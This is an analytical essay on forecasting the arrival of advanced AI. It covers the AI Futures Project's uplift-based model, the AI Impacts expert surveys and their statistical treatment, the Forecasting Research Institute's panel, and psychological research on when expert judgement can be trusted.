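A simple calculation shows which of the two matters more. Start with a horizon of one hour and count 2,000 working hours to the year. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves only another six months. (The real model has doublings that get shorter, so the actual effects differ.)

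Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The same model's test results also went into the new estimate of the doubling time, so one release moved the date earlier in two ways. That may be legitimate, because a person using a model can notice abilities that a test misses, but it is hard to be sure the two pieces of evidence don't overlap.

By August the project's modellers trusted coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, more than time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months, and the level corresponding to an automated coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table varies one input at a time, counting from mid-August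 2026.

| Changed input | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| level needed: 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| doubling time: 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| doubling time: 8 months | June 2029 |
| uplift today: 4 | September 2027 |
| uplift today: 1.2 | May 2029 |
| uplift today: 1.04 | April 2030 |

The project likes this method because the level of uplift needed hardly affects the date, whereas nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. But present uplift is hard to measure. The factor of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey and is probably inflated. The factors of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study that probably underestimates uplift, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The choice among these factors moves the date by more than two and a half years.

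The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The project adjusted this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. The first survey figure was also a median among heavy users, while the second was a geometric mean.

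The full model adds feedback from AI research and can give earlier dates than this arithmetic. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project update quoted a median of October 2027 from the version that uses uplift. Two other methods, which extrapolate the time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The same person guessed the inputs for all three, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The project acknowledges that its team could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

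In November the dates moved again, by more than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share stays at 80%, its own contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

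### Precise dates from uncertain data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also published in November, Naam argued that curves like these don't describe real work. He compared them with records of how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. He attributed the gap to the choice of test tasks, which a computer must be able to mark right or wrong. This excludes the messier parts of a researcher's work.

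This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, but less so for those that rely on uplift, because an assistant that fails at long projects can still double the speed of a programmer who gives it short tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns the overall pace of progress rather than success on tests. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail than OpenAI, so Naam and METR could both be right about different companies.

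Other critics accept the direction of the November update but not its size. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that forecasters should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress. If a forecaster can tell that the next report will probably shorten her timeline, she should shorten it now. The forecasters could answer that outside confirmation of a company's claims is additional evidence. Zvi himself reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR described.

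Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and much the same data, yet in April 2026 their medians for an automated coder were two years apart. Lifland's was mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2028. In the online discussion *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a third forecaster first placed himself between them, then checked his own numbers, found that he was close to Lifland, and remarked that his views weren't very stable. Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, was November 2028. That was a month earlier than his median for a superhuman AI researcher, although TED-AI should come later, if anything. A one-month discrepancy is trivial in a forecast that spans decades, so the month in such a date carries no information.

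Lifland argues in AXRP's *50* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely. The same can be said for an explicit model, because other people can check it, which they cannot do with a number based only on intuition. Titotal could find the steep curve only because the modellers had published it.

Outsiders have done little of this checking. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the influential models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested, by varying their assumptions and comparing predictions with results. One step in that direction is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, published by a METR researcher and mentioned in METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026).

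More testing may not bring the forecast dates closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, one of the economists who think explosive growth is possible. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Both thought these probabilities were close enough that much the same preparations were needed.

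### Forecasts with a condition attached

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some authors had assumed they did not. Since August, its forecasts have been explicitly conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier dates in Kokotajlo's record are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

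The condition matters because, by September, OpenAI had paused some training and the heads of several AI companies wanted a slower pace. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Such a delay would be longer than most of Kokotajlo's revisions since 2025.

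To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for that case. Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2029 without a serious slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15%, or 42%. Her median date is therefore before 2029 in the conditional forecast and later in the unconditional one, even though her view of the technology is the same in both.

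A forecaster who assumes no deliberate slowdown would also be harder to prove wrong. If governments stop the largest training runs in 2027, nobody will learn whether AGI would have arrived in 2028, so the forecast will be void rather than false. If companies only delay a few runs, people will argue about whether that counts as a slowdown. Lifland and his colleagues wrote "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves open what "substantial" means. It would be sensible to specify how large a reduction in computing, or how long a pause, cancels the forecast.

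A forecast of early superintelligence can also prompt a slowdown that prevents it from coming true. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that in July six authors, including Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Their plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. If governments adopted it because they found the early dates convincing, the arrival of superintelligence in 2040 would not be evidence that those dates were wrong about how fast the technology could have advanced.

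A forecast can also bring AGI closer. An investor who reads that AGI is three years away may pay for more chips, and a government may push its companies to build it before a rival country's companies do.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody expects it, and that every ten percentage points in a widely believed forecast lower the chance by four points, because people become more cautious. Announcing 60% would lower the true chance to 36%, but announcing 43% would lower it to about 43%, making the forecast correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecast that remains correct after people react to it exists under fairly general conditions, as long as their reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

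Political reactions are often abrupt. Suppose governments would impose a pause only if the announced chance were above 50%, and the pause would cut the true chance from 60% to 20%. Announcing any number above 50% would make the true chance 20%, and announcing any other number would leave it at 60%, so no single number a forecaster published would be accurate. She could still truthfully say that the chance is 60% without a pause and 20% with one.

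Sarma and colleagues also have a practical reason for recommending conditional questions of this kind. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any particular policy would change that chance.

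## How experts are surveyed and what they answer

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who have worked on the question for years and share a forecasting model. Surveys collect answers from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, who usually have no such model and spend perhaps 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly everyone who answered chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) existed, meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least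 as well as a typical human". The typical respondent gave a year between 2040 and 2050 for the 50% chance.

AI Impacts kept the name HLMI for its own surveys but used a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People still confuse the two definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, quote Müller and Bostrom's wording next to AI Impacts' results. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave a 50% date of 2061. Its respondents were answering a different question from the one asked in 2013, so that date doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

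### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey. The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, then wrote to about 20,000 people and offered each of them $50. They received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the invitations that were delivered.

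To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI. The researchers asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

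Half of the respondents named the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The occupation questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

Three points don't give a probability for every year, so the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. In this family of curves, the chance that the event happens t years from now is proportional to

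t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ (theta) stretches it over a longer or shorter time. A computer searches for the pair of numbers that brings the curve closest to the three answers.

People who had to name the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. For a respondent who gave exactly those answers, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10.2% after 5 years, 50.0% after 20 and 88.4% after 50. The curve also gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about, such as 24% by 2033.

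Among people who had to name probabilities, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The next table shows the average of these answers and the first respondent's curve.

| HLMI exists by | First respondent, from her curve | Second respondent, from his answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| 2043 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 2063 | 81% | 50% | 65% |

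The average reaches 50% in about 2050. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves in the same way, giving the two kinds of question equal weight, and got 2047.

The researchers could not have averaged the years instead, because some people answered "never", which they recorded as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that when people were asked how many years it would take for the full automation of labour to reach a 50% chance, the mean answer was about 784,000 and the median was 70.

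### How the analysis changes the date

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to find out which steps in the analysis matter. A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's points exactly, but often not all three. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Most of the fits were acceptable, though, and using more flexible curves that pass through every point hardly changed the combined forecast.

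The method of combining the curves has a larger effect. If three people give an event a 2%, 10% and 90% chance, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. In the survey data, the median starts below the mean and later rises above it, so the median forecast concentrates more of the probability in fewer years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

His other big change was to combine the HLMI question with a similar one about the full automation of labour, which asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

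| Answers used | How they are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (full automation) | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski found that his methods gave 50% dates similar to those of Grace and colleagues when he kept the two questions apart. For occupations, his reconstruction gave 2110, while they published 2116. The 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from counting both questions.

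He is much more confident that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Opinions about occupations are even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large group considers full automation nearly impossible and another considers it nearly certain, so few respondents hold a view close to the average. The researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

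### The results of four surveys

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | more than 60 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues later changed the 2022 date for HLMI to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.

Reports of these results sometimes compare the years remaining instead of the forecast dates, which makes the change look larger. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives the wait for HLMI as 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, but six years had passed, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those 27 years had passed, and the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

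Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the others. The small change in forecasts for narrower tasks is harder to explain. For the 32 tasks repeated from the previous survey, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Researchers may have concluded that progress on these tasks would lead to general ability sooner than they had thought, or their answers to the broad question may be more sensitive to the mood at the time, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

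The fourth survey was already old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the names.

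The respondents answered in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Cunningham and colleagues took as the starting point for measuring how much AI speeds up research. The date of 2042 therefore doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. Nobody has published a newer survey with the same questions, but going by the trend, one conducted today may well give a date in the 2030s.

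Even an exact date for HLMI would not establish when an intelligence explosion would occur. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the median chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers have barely changed since 2016, even though researchers now expect HLMI much sooner.

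### Every task or every occupation

The two dates in each survey are very hard to reconcile, because researchers put full automation more than half a century after HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks: a surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts and stitches, and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what work would be left for the surgeon. Full automation should therefore arrive with HLMI or very shortly after it.

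Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who answered the question about full automation had first dated the automation of four specific jobs and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last.
- They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
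- They may have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the question was about what machines could do.

The first explanation can't account for much of the gap. The median respondent who had to name probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, assuming no disruption, but full automation only a 10% chance within 50. If both milestones are really the same event, a respondent can hold both views only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that something will disrupt science. With a 20% chance of no disruption, the undisrupted futures alone contribute 20% × 50%, which already makes 10%. (The two medians come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough check.)

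Physical work doesn't seem to be enough to explain why full automation should take until 2116 either. The researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. The hardest of the 39 specific tasks in the survey was mathematical. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. None of these tasks helps to explain the 2116 date.

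More plausibly, thinking about particular jobs makes people notice obstacles. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). The respondents were AI researchers, so many of them were apparently thinking of work like their own, whose difficulties they know best.

This effect could make the later date more careful and therefore better, or it could make people imagine obstacles that machines would easily get around. The survey can't show which is happening. The earlier date is also questionable, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, yet its 50% date of 2047 is three years before the date for the hardest single task on the list.

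The public mostly hears the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. *2022 AI expert survey results* calls its own headline biased because it leaves out the question about full automation.

### Self-selection and wording

At least 85% of the researchers who receive an invitation don't answer, and those who do may have unusual opinions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size (Grace, in *FAQ*). An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

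Critics mainly suspect that people who worry about AI are more willing to take part in the survey. Grace replies that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit because of what the survey asked. Her best evidence is that the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe stays the same when she excludes everyone who had thought at least a moderate amount about smarter-than-human machines.

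This answers the charge about risk well, but it is less helpful for dates. The invitation doesn't mention the questions about extinction, but people can still tell that the survey is about AI progress, and those who expect dramatic progress may be keener to reply. If the people who replied give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and those who didn't would have given 40%, then with a response rate of 15% the average across everyone invited would be 41.5%, and the 50% date would be later.

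One measured difference in response rates biases the result the other way, toward later dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would probably not change much. If they made up 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of the respondents, and weighting them correctly would make the forecast date less than a year earlier.

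A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias, but it reduces random error. In a poll of about a hundred people, a result near 50% can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, even if the pollster chose them at random. With 1,580 people, the margin is about two and a half points. Differences in wording can matter more than either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred slower progress, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% preferred the current speed. Researchers may have changed their minds in the two years between the surveys, but the surveys also asked different people different questions.

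Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the wording of the AI Impacts questions about extinction. Grace replies that several versions of those questions got similar answers. The dates, however, did vary with the wording. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put the 50% date for HLMI in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it in 2057. Earlier surveys showed the same difference.

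Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they combine the answers to both. This makes the headline date less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but if one wording is right, the combined date is still years off. Grace accepts that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but defends asking for them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated assumptions.

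Comparisons over time are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same. If a wording always adds about ten years to the answers, it doesn't affect the difference between surveys. Even the longer of the two answers from 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years from 2022. The shift to earlier dates is therefore real, at least in what these researchers say.

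### A panel that answers repeatedly

AI Impacts contacts a new set of authors for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (In a footnote,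 the institute describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

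Without that assumption the date is later. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

The panel's date is later than 2042, even though AGI in this sense is in most respects easier to achieve than HLMI. It doesn't require any physical work, and the machines can cost more than people. The panel also answered more than a year after the latest AI Impacts respondents, in a period of rapid progress, which is another reason to expect an earlier date. The difference may be entirely due to the panel having different members. But they also had to predict a commercial product that most of the panel would recognise as AGI, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five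 years to accept it should answer 2045.

Predictions of a panel's answers are easy to misreport. In one early question, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose a scenario of "rapid" AI progress as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. Their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, which can be a very different number. If everyone were certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought a majority would choose it. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism, apparently with help from titotal, who had also found the problems in the *AI 2027* models.

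The panel's experts expect AGI about twenty years after a model can usually complete a day's programming. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028 and members of the public gave 2037. Kokotajlo's forecasts put AGI a few years at most after models reach this level, so the disagreement is largely about what happens from then on.

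The institute has also asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave level 10 an 8.5% chance. A change as large as the rise of humans is arguably closer to the original idea of a singularity than HLMI or AGI is.

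The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the institute could compare each person's two answers. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people changed their forecast little, but about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much, although they had all seen the same news about AI in those months.

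## When expert judgement can be trusted

Panellists who have followed the same news sometimes revise their forecasts in opposite directions. A reader then has to decide whom to believe, or whether knowing a lot about AI helps anyone predict when its milestones will arrive. Psychologists have studied for decades when expert judgement can be trusted, and their answer depends more on the task than on the expert.

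### How people become good judges

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert judgement. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often found a good plan at once without comparing alternatives. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

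They trust an expert's intuition if there are stable signs of what will happen and the expert has had long practice at reading them, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in one intensive care unit could pick out newborn babies with dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Infections have early signs, and nurses soon learn whether they were right. Share traders also get quick feedback, but they learn little from it because the share price already reflects any public information that could predict its changes. Larrick and Feiler similarly argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

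In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different kinds of work. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud.

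The same holds for weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that accuracy differed far more between forecasting tasks than between forecasters. So it is not much use to ask whether someone is an expert without specifying the task. An AI researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may be excellent at judging which one will work next week but have no ability to predict the year in which machines will surpass humans.

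An expert will have trouble telling whether her own intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein found no inner feeling that separates a skilled intuition from a worthless one, and people can be very confident in both.

### Dating a singularity as a task

Forecasters have had no earlier singularities to practise on. A forecaster can practise by making repeated forecasts, but she learns little from the results. Suppose a researcher has predicted every year since 1990 that AGI is twenty years away. By the end of 2026, her seventeen forecasts from 1990 to 2006 have all failed. But they all failed for the same reason, that AGI hasn't arrived yet, and she can't work out from this whether her next forecast should be 2030 or 2130.

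Some technological trends are stable, and some long-range forecasts based on slow-moving quantities have done well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists one from 1980 that put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 3% of the actual number. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by then. The price of computing has also fallen fairly steadily, but no past case shows how much computing AGI needs, so Cotra had to choose her weights by judgement.

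Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared AI prediction with Shanteau's ten contrasts between tasks that favour good expert judgement and tasks that don't. They found only one feature clearly in its favour, which is that people expect and tolerate errors. They also noted that forecasters can make the task more favourable by splitting the problem into parts and training on related questions that get answers.

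They also recommend explicit models, because simple formulas often beat the experts who supply the criteria for them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with professionals. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. This supports models of AI progress less than it seems to, because a formula that predicts which patients will relapse is based on many similar patients whose outcomes are known. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using a formula include having such a body of cases and a low risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A model of when AGI will arrive meets neither condition, though outsiders can at least check its assumptions.

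### What Tetlock found about political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political forecasters in the mid-1980s. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Each participant rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

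In Philip Tetlock's research, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than chance. Those who drew on many sources and readily said "however", whom he called foxes, did slightly better than chance.

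Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

Tetlock's data do not fully support that verdict. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts clearly beat undergraduates, and also relays the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock is harder on experts than they deserve. Gardner and Tetlock make the more moderate claim that knowledge helps up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate adds very little beyond that.

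It is unclear how much of this applies to technology. The Arab revolts of 2011 began with the protest of one Tunisian fruit seller, whereas AI development depends partly on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build and can be counted by outsiders. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this kind of difference matters. It scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear weapons programmes also need large, slow investments, so forecasting AI may be more like forecasting their spread than forecasting border changes.

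But chips are only part of what AI needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from money and hard work, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, which takes insight. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing to a date for AGI therefore have to show that grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skipped this step.

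The success of the "more of the same" rule is also easy to misuse. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who said every year from 1956 that it wouldn't come within the year would have been right nearly eighty times and wrong once. Her excellent score would be no evidence that she could predict the arrival itself, which is what matters.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

For the best-known study of AI predictions, two researchers working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. Some of these choices are debatable. For example, "within a hundred years" can be recorded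 as fifty years earlier than "in about a hundred years".

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about the field, including the one that AI is always about twenty years away. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and they called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

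The other joke, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the joke.

Their most quoted result was that experts did no better than laymen. Of the 33 predictions they counted as non-expert, 13 fell in the same range of 16 to 25 years, and the two graphs looked almost identical. So did a graph of the 15 predictions that had already failed, from which they inferred that recent forecasters might be repeating old mistakes. (This last comparison is weaker than it looks. By 2012, no prediction of AI in 75 years could have failed, because the oldest ones were only about sixty years old.)

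Four years later, Katja Grace noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the comparison to a column that recorded how each person had reached a date. One of its labels was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion. Of the predictions, 62 had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistakenly treated the label as a record of who was an expert.

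Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec were therefore in both groups, as experts when they gave no reasons and as laymen when they did. Armstrong supplied new figures with people sorted by occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reanalyses the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries. The table combines Armstrong's figures with this reanalysis. "AGI researchers" are people who worked specifically on general intelligence, and the last column gives the median year by which forecasters since 2000 thought human-level AI more likely than not.

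| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead (Armstrong) | Dates over 75 years ahead (Armstrong) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

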